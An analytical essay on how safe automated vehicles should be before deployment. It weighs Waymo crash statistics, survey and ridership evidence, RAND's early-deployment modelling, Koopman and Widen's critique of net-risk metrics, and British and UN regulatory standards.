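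Jang examined whether automated vehicles get hit more often because they brake abruptly. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while human-driven vehicles were hit as often as they hit others. Automated vehicles were stopped in 52 percent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles, so Jang found no sign that unusual stops were to blame. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply for no reason may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

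Companies have also made their cars more assertive, and in one case NHTSA objected. Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, let the driver choose a driving profile. With the most assertive profile, the car followed others more closely, changed lanes more often and could roll through stop signs. It did this at up to 5.6 mph at all-way stops if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, so a planner trained on recordings of them might well have learned it. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

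In late 2025 Waymo said it had made its cars more assertive, which is another move toward human habits. The company considered the change necessary to run a larger service in San Francisco's busy traffic. The published crash rates pool all software versions since the service began, so they don't show how this change affected safety. Waymo says that splitting the data into shorter periods would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions.

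A company can also be cautious about where its cars drive. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle roadworks. NHTSA's data contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the company did not wait for a crash there before acting.

Delay is harder to measure than crashes. Waymo's comparison includes a crash in which someone drives into a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not the delay to the traffic behind it. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that dashboards of overall crash rates can obscure unusual situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. According to Infobae, officials in some large American cities have cited disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs as reasons for not letting Waymo operate there. Reducing injuries further would not address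 either concern.

### Paid trips and declining comfort

Waymo's trips are evidence of revealed preference, which earlier surveys could not provide. On each trip, somebody chose and paid for a driverless car over a human driver, a bus or staying at home. Waymo provided 10,000 trips a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was selling more than 500,000 a week with about 4,000 cars.

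Stated preferences moved the other way over much of this time. Each year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, surveys a sample designed to represent the US population. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis and fully automated private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also increasingly preferred assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

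The opposite trends for trains and cars suggest that people have not simply turned against automation. A preference for systems they can supervise also fits the finding that people want more margin when they can't take control. But malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation, including those that keep a driver in charge, so a desire for control can't be the whole explanation.

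Ridership can rise while comfort falls, because a small minority of enthusiasts can take a large number of trips. In a metropolitan area of 5 million people, robotaxis would carry out 500,000 trips a week if one person in ten used them once a week and everyone else refused ever to ride. Waymo's actual trips are spread over several cities, and most people in a national survey have probably never had the chance to ride in one of its cars.

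The number of trips is weak evidence of how the average person feels. Half a million trips a week could come from 500,000 people trying the service once or from 50,000 people using it ten times each, and the second would be much stronger evidence of satisfaction. Trips also depend on how many cars a company has and where the authorities let it operate. In 2025 eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million trips a week by early 2026 if growth continued at the same pace. Waymo was providing about half that many in September, but a shortage of cars would limit the total just as a shortage of willing passengers would.

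Riders' choices are also limited evidence of their safety preferences. Someone who pays for a ride may like having the car to herself or not having to talk to a driver, and may never have looked up a crash rate. Her choice does show that distrust, fear and any extra cost or waiting together don't outweigh the benefits for her. If she gave one of the strictest survey answers, it doesn't describe her behavior. But her choice doesn't show that she would accept a car only as safe as an average driver, since Waymo's cars appear to be a good deal safer than that.

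Riding in an automated vehicle may still change people's minds, as it seemed to in the British trials. But the participants in those trials and Waymo's customers all chose to ride, so people who dislike the idea are missing from both groups. To find out how a ride changes opinion in the population, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random sample and then survey everyone they invited, including those who declined.

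### Response to single crashes

Two crashes had larger consequences than their effect on crash rates would suggest. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and close the companies' automated-driving programs.

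The Cruise crash also shows how a cautious rule can go wrong. After an impact, the software was supposed to move the car out of traffic and stop at the side of the road. It had not recognized that a person was under the car, so it pulled over with her there, and a larger penalty for hitting people would not have prevented this. The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision.

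The public reacted to Cruise's conduct as well as to the injury. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the state's regulator also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operation everywhere. The case therefore can't show how people would have responded to the same crash followed by full disclosure. No one outside the company can properly compare its earlier record with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes during Cruise's driverless operation, but didn't have the distances needed to calculate a crash rate.

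Waymo has also had incidents but has kept its service. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that a Waymo car carrying a passenger ran over a dog. After that and another animal's death, locals protested, and Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's governing board, urged California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether automated cars could operate in their communities. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

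Waymo's trips roughly doubled between April 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes the motorcyclist's death. This suggests that such incidents don't drive most customers away. They could still have deterred new customers or kept Waymo from getting permission to expand, since total trips could grow despite either.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. The British workshops support him to some extent, because participants seldom found excuses for an automated vehicle involved in an incident. But a single crash by software can also be more informative than a single crash by a person. If one driver misjudges a gap, that is little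 evidence about other drivers, whereas if the software misjudges one, every car that runs it may do the same until the company corrects it. A strong reaction to one crash is therefore reasonable when the crash exposes a fault that hasn't yet had time to show up in the fleet's crash rate.

### Better attention or more caution

An engineer cannot use Waymo's figures or the IIHS study to determine how large a collision penalty should be, because fleets can reach the same crash rate in very different ways. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead about one-eleventh as often as human drivers did. If human drivers stay one second behind and react too late in one emergency out of 50, a fleet could match Waymo's rate by keeping the same gap and reacting too late in one emergency out of 550. It could also match that rate with ordinary human reactions and a gap of 2.2 seconds, if risk falls with headway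 along the exponential curve from the previous section.

Only the first fleet could have learned its cost function from the woman on the motorway. The two fleets' crash tables would look the same, but the fleets would differ in how long trips take, how often other cars cut in, and how passengers feel.

Some of Waymo's advantage must come from driving style, broadly defined. The company designs its cars to obey speed limits, which more than half of American drivers exceed on main roads when traffic allows. Replacing the human driver also removes the risks of drinking and phone use, regardless of how much weight the software gives to avoiding collisions. The crash reductions also reflect wider vision, faster reactions and help from remote staff, whom the cars can contact in confusing situations.

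Crash types can reflect driving style, but each pattern has more than one possible explanation. Jang found that turns across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Driverless vehicles may be more cautious and wait for longer gaps, but they may also judge gaps of the same length more accurately or take routes with fewer such turns. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stopped in 65 percent of cases and the human-driven one in 6 percent. The automated vehicle may have stopped because it detected the other vehicle approaching, or it may have stopped for no good reason and the other driver was trying to get around it.

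More miles would make these percentages more precise but would not separate the explanations. To separate them, a company would have to publish the headways its cars keep in normal driving, the gaps they accept at junctions and how early they brake. Researchers could then compare those with recordings of human drivers on the same streets. The company could also rerun recorded encounters in simulation, keeping the sensors and reactions unchanged and reducing only the weight the planner gives to avoiding collisions. If crashes hardly increased, most of the safety would be coming from perception and attention, and the cars could drive more like their passengers do with few additional crashes.

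## The case for each target, and the standards regulators have set

Suppose a company reran its recorded encounters that way and found that its cars could follow as closely as the woman on the motorway does while crashing only a fifth as often as human drivers. It would still have to decide whether they should follow that closely. Crash data can show how much a shorter gap raises the risk of a crash, but not whether the benefits justify that risk or whose view should count.

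### Permission to drive and the planner's target

The question "how safe is safe enough?" applies both when a regulator decides whether a vehicle may use public roads and when a developer decides how the vehicle's planner should trade risk against travel time.

In the earlier example, human drivers had one collision every 500,000 km. Suppose a regulator admits any vehicle with at most half that rate, and a company has two versions of its software. One takes 20 minutes for a 10 km trip and has a collision every 2.5 million km. The other takes 21 minutes and has a collision every 5 million km. Both easily meet the regulator's limit, so the limit doesn't determine which version is better. The slower version adds 500,000 minutes to passengers' travel time for each collision it avoids, so the choice depends on whether a collision is worse than losing that much time.

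The safety multiples found in surveys, such as four to five times as safe as human drivers, mostly concern whether to permit a vehicle, whereas recorded human driving mostly concerns how its planner should aim to drive. A country could refuse to permit any vehicle less than five times as safe as human drivers and still let approved vehicles keep the same gaps that human drivers do. Survey respondents may also have more than one safety level in mind. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a 2018 survey by Liu and others, which found that a vehicle four to five times as safe might be tolerable but that it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

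### Driving as people drive

The oldest argument for learning from behavior is that drivers make trade-offs on every trip. A driver who drops back to a two-second gap lets other cars cut in, and one who slows down arrives later. A survey respondent can ask for a car ten times as safe without giving anything up.

Survey answers may also contain errors that an engineer shouldn't build into a car. Shariff and colleagues link people's high safety demands to aversion to algorithms and inflated ratings of their own driving, and warn that these demands could delay a technology that saves lives. They also suggest that advocates of automated vehicles have put too much emphasis on safety. But when they lowered people's self-ratings in an experiment, the level of safety people required of self-driving cars did not drop significantly. The demands may therefore have other causes, some of them reasonable.

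Human-like driving is also easier for other road users to predict. Koopman and Widen note that people often attribute low-speed rear-end crashes to automated cars braking when the driver behind sees no reason for it. A respondent to a British government call for evidence worried that overcautious automated cars might provoke more aggressive driving by humans.

Predictability is a good reason to copy how people move, but a weaker reason to copy their safety margins. A car can brake progressively and signal its intentions as a good driver does while staying two seconds behind the car ahead instead of one. Some predictable human habits, such as rolling through stop signs, are illegal. Koopman and Widen argue that if companies find a traffic law too restrictive, they should lobby to change it and obey it in the meantime.

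### Asking people instead

Driving records mix choices with lapses and misjudged risks, so even someone who believes that preferences should decide how automated vehicles drive has a reason to ask people directly. Drivers also impose risk on others. When the woman on the motorway follows at one second, the people in front share the danger without having agreed to it. Suppose a rear-end crash does as much harm in their car as in hers, and she considers only the harm in her own. Even if she knows the risk exactly, a planner that learns from her following distance will count only half of the crash's total harm.

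Surveys can include people who never drive. They can also ask about total road deaths instead of the respondent's own risk, as the main survey by Liu and colleagues did. But an average answer doesn't show that everyone consents. If half the respondents accept a risk, the other half still face it, and as NPR Illinois' *Study Backs Getting Driverless Cars On The Road* (2017) points out, nobody can choose not to have a self-driving car behind them in traffic.

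A passenger has also given up control, and Liu and colleagues expect people to set stricter standards for an activity that is new and less controllable. Even if an injury is equally bad for a driver and a passenger, the passenger can't slow down when she wants more safety, so the car should arguably start with a margin that suits cautious passengers, or let them set it. This argument is a stronger reason to ask passengers about gaps and speeds than to require any particular crash rate.

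Liu and colleagues also prefer surveys because, before automated vehicles are in wide use, researchers have no choices to observe and too little information for a formal cost-benefit analysis. That reason is weaker now that people buy hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

### Calculating the trade-off, or copying an ideal driver

Drivers and survey respondents could both be wrong about how much time a given gain in safety is worth. Knox and colleagues propose building cost-benefit analysis into the reward function. This analysis would use measured crash rates instead of perceived ones and count the harm to everyone.

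If an hour of travel time is worth $25, a figure chosen for illustration, the official American value of a statistical life equals 568,000 hours of travel. The states that raised their speed limits in 1987 accepted one death for every 125,000 hours saved. A planner that used the official value would give a death about 4.5 times as much weight as those states did. This is a ratio of weights, so its resemblance to the survey multiple is a coincidence. The number of deaths the higher weight would prevent depends on how quickly risk falls as caution increases.

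This approach still depends on preferences, because the value of a statistical life is based on them. Some people also object to it because it calculates with lives. According to Koopman and Widen, a German government ethics commission in 2017 rejected offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, though it allowed that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified.

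Using an ideal driver as the target avoids putting an explicit price on safety. Courts already judge people by such a standard, since negligence means taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A driver who runs a red light can't defend herself by showing that many others do it, or that she is willing to accept the risk. But a careful driver doesn't drive at 30 km/h on the motorway, so the standard already assumes that some risk is worth taking to save time. Convention has set how much risk is acceptable, and it could be wrong too.

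### Deploying early or waiting

The best-known calculation of the extra road deaths that would result from a strict threshold comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated vehicles. It bases these estimates on the user's assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly automated vehicles will spread, whether they will increase travel, and how safe both they and conventional cars will become. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs.

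In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare three rules, which would allow automated vehicles to be sold once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. These correspond to safety multiples of 1.1, 4 and 10, so the middle rule is close to what the surveys by Liu and colleagues suggest. Kalra and Groves started from the 2015 American rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles.

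Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10 percent rule saved more lives than either stricter rule in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in every condition over 30 years. The 15-year savings were thousands of lives according to the article, but can reach hundreds of thousands according to a passage it quotes from the study. Over 30 years, the margin was often more than half a million lives.

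RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than average | About 90% safer |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles automated by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

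Early introduction saves more lives mainly because automated cars already do much of the driving by the time the delayed ones would go on sale. A rough version of the calculation assumes 37,000 deaths a year without automated vehicles and linear growth in uptake and safety. Under these assumptions, early introduction saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and delayed introduction about 400,000, almost the same ratio as in RAND's scenarios. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

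The result depends heavily on how much the cars improve after launch. If the early cars stayed 10 percent safer than average, they would save only about 90,000 lives by 2070, and waiting would be much better. Waiting would also cause almost no additional deaths if developers could make cars 90 percent safer within about six years without selling any. *The Enemy of Good* calls such rapid improvement implausible without widespread deployment.

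Waymo has nevertheless passed the 75 percent mark for injuries with a small fleet, at least in the cities where it drove. The IIHS study found that its cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, an injury multiple of 5.3, over about 50 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in about eight minutes. But the cars had to be deployed to drive those miles, and nobody could have shown beforehand that they would do so well.

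RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. The model is public, so anyone can check how the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

### Could early crashes cost more lives?

Liu and colleagues reply that cars only slightly safer than average would still have many crashes, and that people might overreact and refuse to use them. In the rough calculation, early introduction loses its advantage if uptake is about half as fast as assumed, with automated cars doing half of all driving by 2070 instead of 80 percent by 2060. Slower uptake would also give the cars fewer miles to learn from, so the advantage could disappear sooner. Uber and Cruise each gave up after a single crash, but Waymo kept growing after Cruise's, so the damage from one company's crash doesn't have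 to spread to the whole industry.

Shariff and colleagues add that few people would ride in the early cars, since only 11 percent of their respondents would accept a car 10 percent safer than average. Those few could be enough at first, because with straight-line growth, automated cars wouldn't do 11 percent of the driving until five or six years after their launch, when they would be about 40 percent safer.

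Kalra and Groves acknowledge, in a passage quoted by NPR Illinois, that people's willingness to accept a technological risk depends partly on whether they control it and can choose to avoid it. Kalra told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

A 10 percent threshold is also almost impossible to check. At the American traffic death rate, a fleet that was 10 percent safer would have to drive roughly 24 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this with 95 percent confidence. That is about 90 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. A large improvement can be detected much sooner, especially in injury data, which gives regulators a reason to ask for one even if they agree with RAND in principle.

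Without such evidence, a regulator who means to allow cars that are slightly safer than average may allow some that are slightly more dangerous. Koopman and Widen object to exposing today's road users to extra risk to make future ones safer. They also question how much a future benefit should count when it may never arrive.

### Risks hidden in a better average

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a lawyer, agree that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough. They quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Society might reject it despite the net saving of 900 lives. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises the same concern about cyclists.

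A planner that minimized only the total number of expected deaths would increase the risk to one group of road users whenever doing so lowered the total. A developer can prevent this by capping each group's risk at the level human drivers impose and minimizing the total within those caps. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more risk than before, and suggested that automated vehicles drive in a way that reduces existing inequalities in risk.

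Such caps can increase total deaths. In the example with the pedestrians, keeping the vehicle off the road would result in a net 900 more deaths. Compliance is also hard to verify because small groups have few crashes. The three cyclist crashes in the IIHS study, for example, were too few to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for cyclists than human drivers are. And if a regulator tested 20 groups separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one group would appear worse off even if none was.

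Comparing different cars can also hide risk. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than average only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Those same cars are more dangerous with the automated driver on than with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, since the gain from emergency braking offsets the harm done by the automated driver.

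Koopman and Widen's other main objection is that a good overall safety record does not excuse negligent driving in a single crash. A person's previous record would not excuse her for running a red light and killing a pedestrian on a crossing. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If an automated car caused the same crash, they would judge the software by the same standard of care as a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible.

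A fleet that halves road deaths can stay on the road even if its manufacturer has to pay for negligent crashes. A regulator can use the crash rate to decide whether the fleet may operate, while a court decides whether the company owes damages for a particular crash.

Koopman and Widen also want automated vehicles to do more than avoid legal blame. They describe a crash in which a robotaxi predicted that a speeding car would turn off the road, turned across the car's path, and then stopped in that lane. The company blamed the other driver, but a more careful robotaxi would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes than human drivers and to be in fewer crashes overall.

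### What regulators have chosen

Great Britain's standard for automated vehicles is the careful and competent human driver, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as an existing legal benchmark for people. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport minister to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as such drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

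Two official law reform bodies put forward three possible standards, a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which standard to use. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver, 56 percent of respondents were in favor and 39 percent were against.

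The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving. In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed not setting one. The department argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than international rules require would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. RAND made a similar argument against waiting, but the department's benchmark is well above the average driver.

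In the department's summary of earlier responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents thought that comparing the vehicles with human drivers was unambitious, because people expect far more of trains and aircraft. Others doubted that anyone had a practical way to make the comparison on a large scale. They suggested first checking whether a company had followed good engineering practice, and comparing crash rates later.

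The statement is still a draft. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, it has ten principles covering vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026) expects the government to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the department hopes to have all the rules in place by late 2027.

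The department assumes that roads will become safer overall if each vehicle drives like a careful and competent driver. That is likely but not guaranteed, because cheap automated travel could increase traffic. If automated vehicles crash half as often per kilometre but people travel more than twice as far in them, total crashes go up.

A planned United Nations regulation, worded almost the same as the British Act, would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system and present structured evidence that their vehicles are free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

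Koopman and Widen describe absence of unreasonable risk as the prevailing criterion in the European Union and the United States. In Europe, a manufacturer must pass independent tests and obtain a government certificate before selling a vehicle. In the United States, as they described it in early 2024, manufacturers certified their own vehicles under federal safety standards, and no federal agency approved the vehicles before sale. Some of those standards still assumed that a car had a steering wheel and a driver's seat, so companies that wanted to leave these out sought exemptions.

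American regulators mostly act after a problem appears. The recall of Tesla's rolling-stop feature shows that they can reject a behavior without first establishing that it raises the crash rate. Their standard of "unreasonable risk" doesn't specify how many times safer than a human driver an automated vehicle must be, so a manufacturer can't calculate a collision penalty from it.

Koopman and Widen identify a different main principle in Britain, to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a company that has met a minimum standard still has to make its cars safer if it can do so at a reasonable cost. In the earlier example, both versions of the software would pass a fixed limit, but the company would have to justify not using the safer one.

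### From a careful driver to a test

Driving examiners already judge people's driving by watching it. Two British agencies have adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter examiner training. Respondents to the British call for evidence also pointed to the "speed, space, surprise, consequence" model, which turns careful driving into measurable criteria, such as how a car adjusts its speed.

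A driving test covers only a few situations, so developers also use computer models of a good driver. Waymo models a reference driver who is sober and always looks at the hazard. To use such a model, engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation and simulate how the reference driver would respond, using a set reaction time and braking strength. They then run the automated vehicle's software in the same situation. If the reference driver avoids the crash and the software doesn't, the software has failed to match a careful driver there.

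For example, suppose a van pulls out ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and every driver can brake at 7 m/s². The reaction times are made up.

| Driver | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result if the van is 25 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted person | 2 seconds | 41.6 m | Hits it at 50 km/h |
| Reference driver | 1 second | 27.7 m | Hits it at 22 km/h |
| Automated car | 0.5 seconds | 20.7 m | Stops in time |

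The automated car beats the reference driver here. But a very careful driver might have noticed that the van was about to pull out and slowed to 40 km/h. With her one-second reaction time, she would need only 19.9 metres to stop, slightly less than the automated car needs at 50 km/h. A test that starts both drivers at the same speed rewards fast reactions but not anticipation, which the British workshop participants considered a central part of good driving.

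The developers of a reference driver model have to decide how fast it approaches a hazard and how much room it leaves. Recordings can supply the reaction times of attentive people, but also taking speeds and gaps from them would bring ordinary risk-taking back into the standard. If the model copies a recorded one-second gap to the car in front on the motorway, an automated vehicle can match it without being any more cautious than the recorded drivers.

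Comparing a car with the reference driver also measures only how well the car copes with danger, not how often it gets into danger. A car that is half as likely to crash in each emergency but gets into three times as many will crash more often. The British Act requires the government to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year, which could reveal this problem once the cars are on the road.
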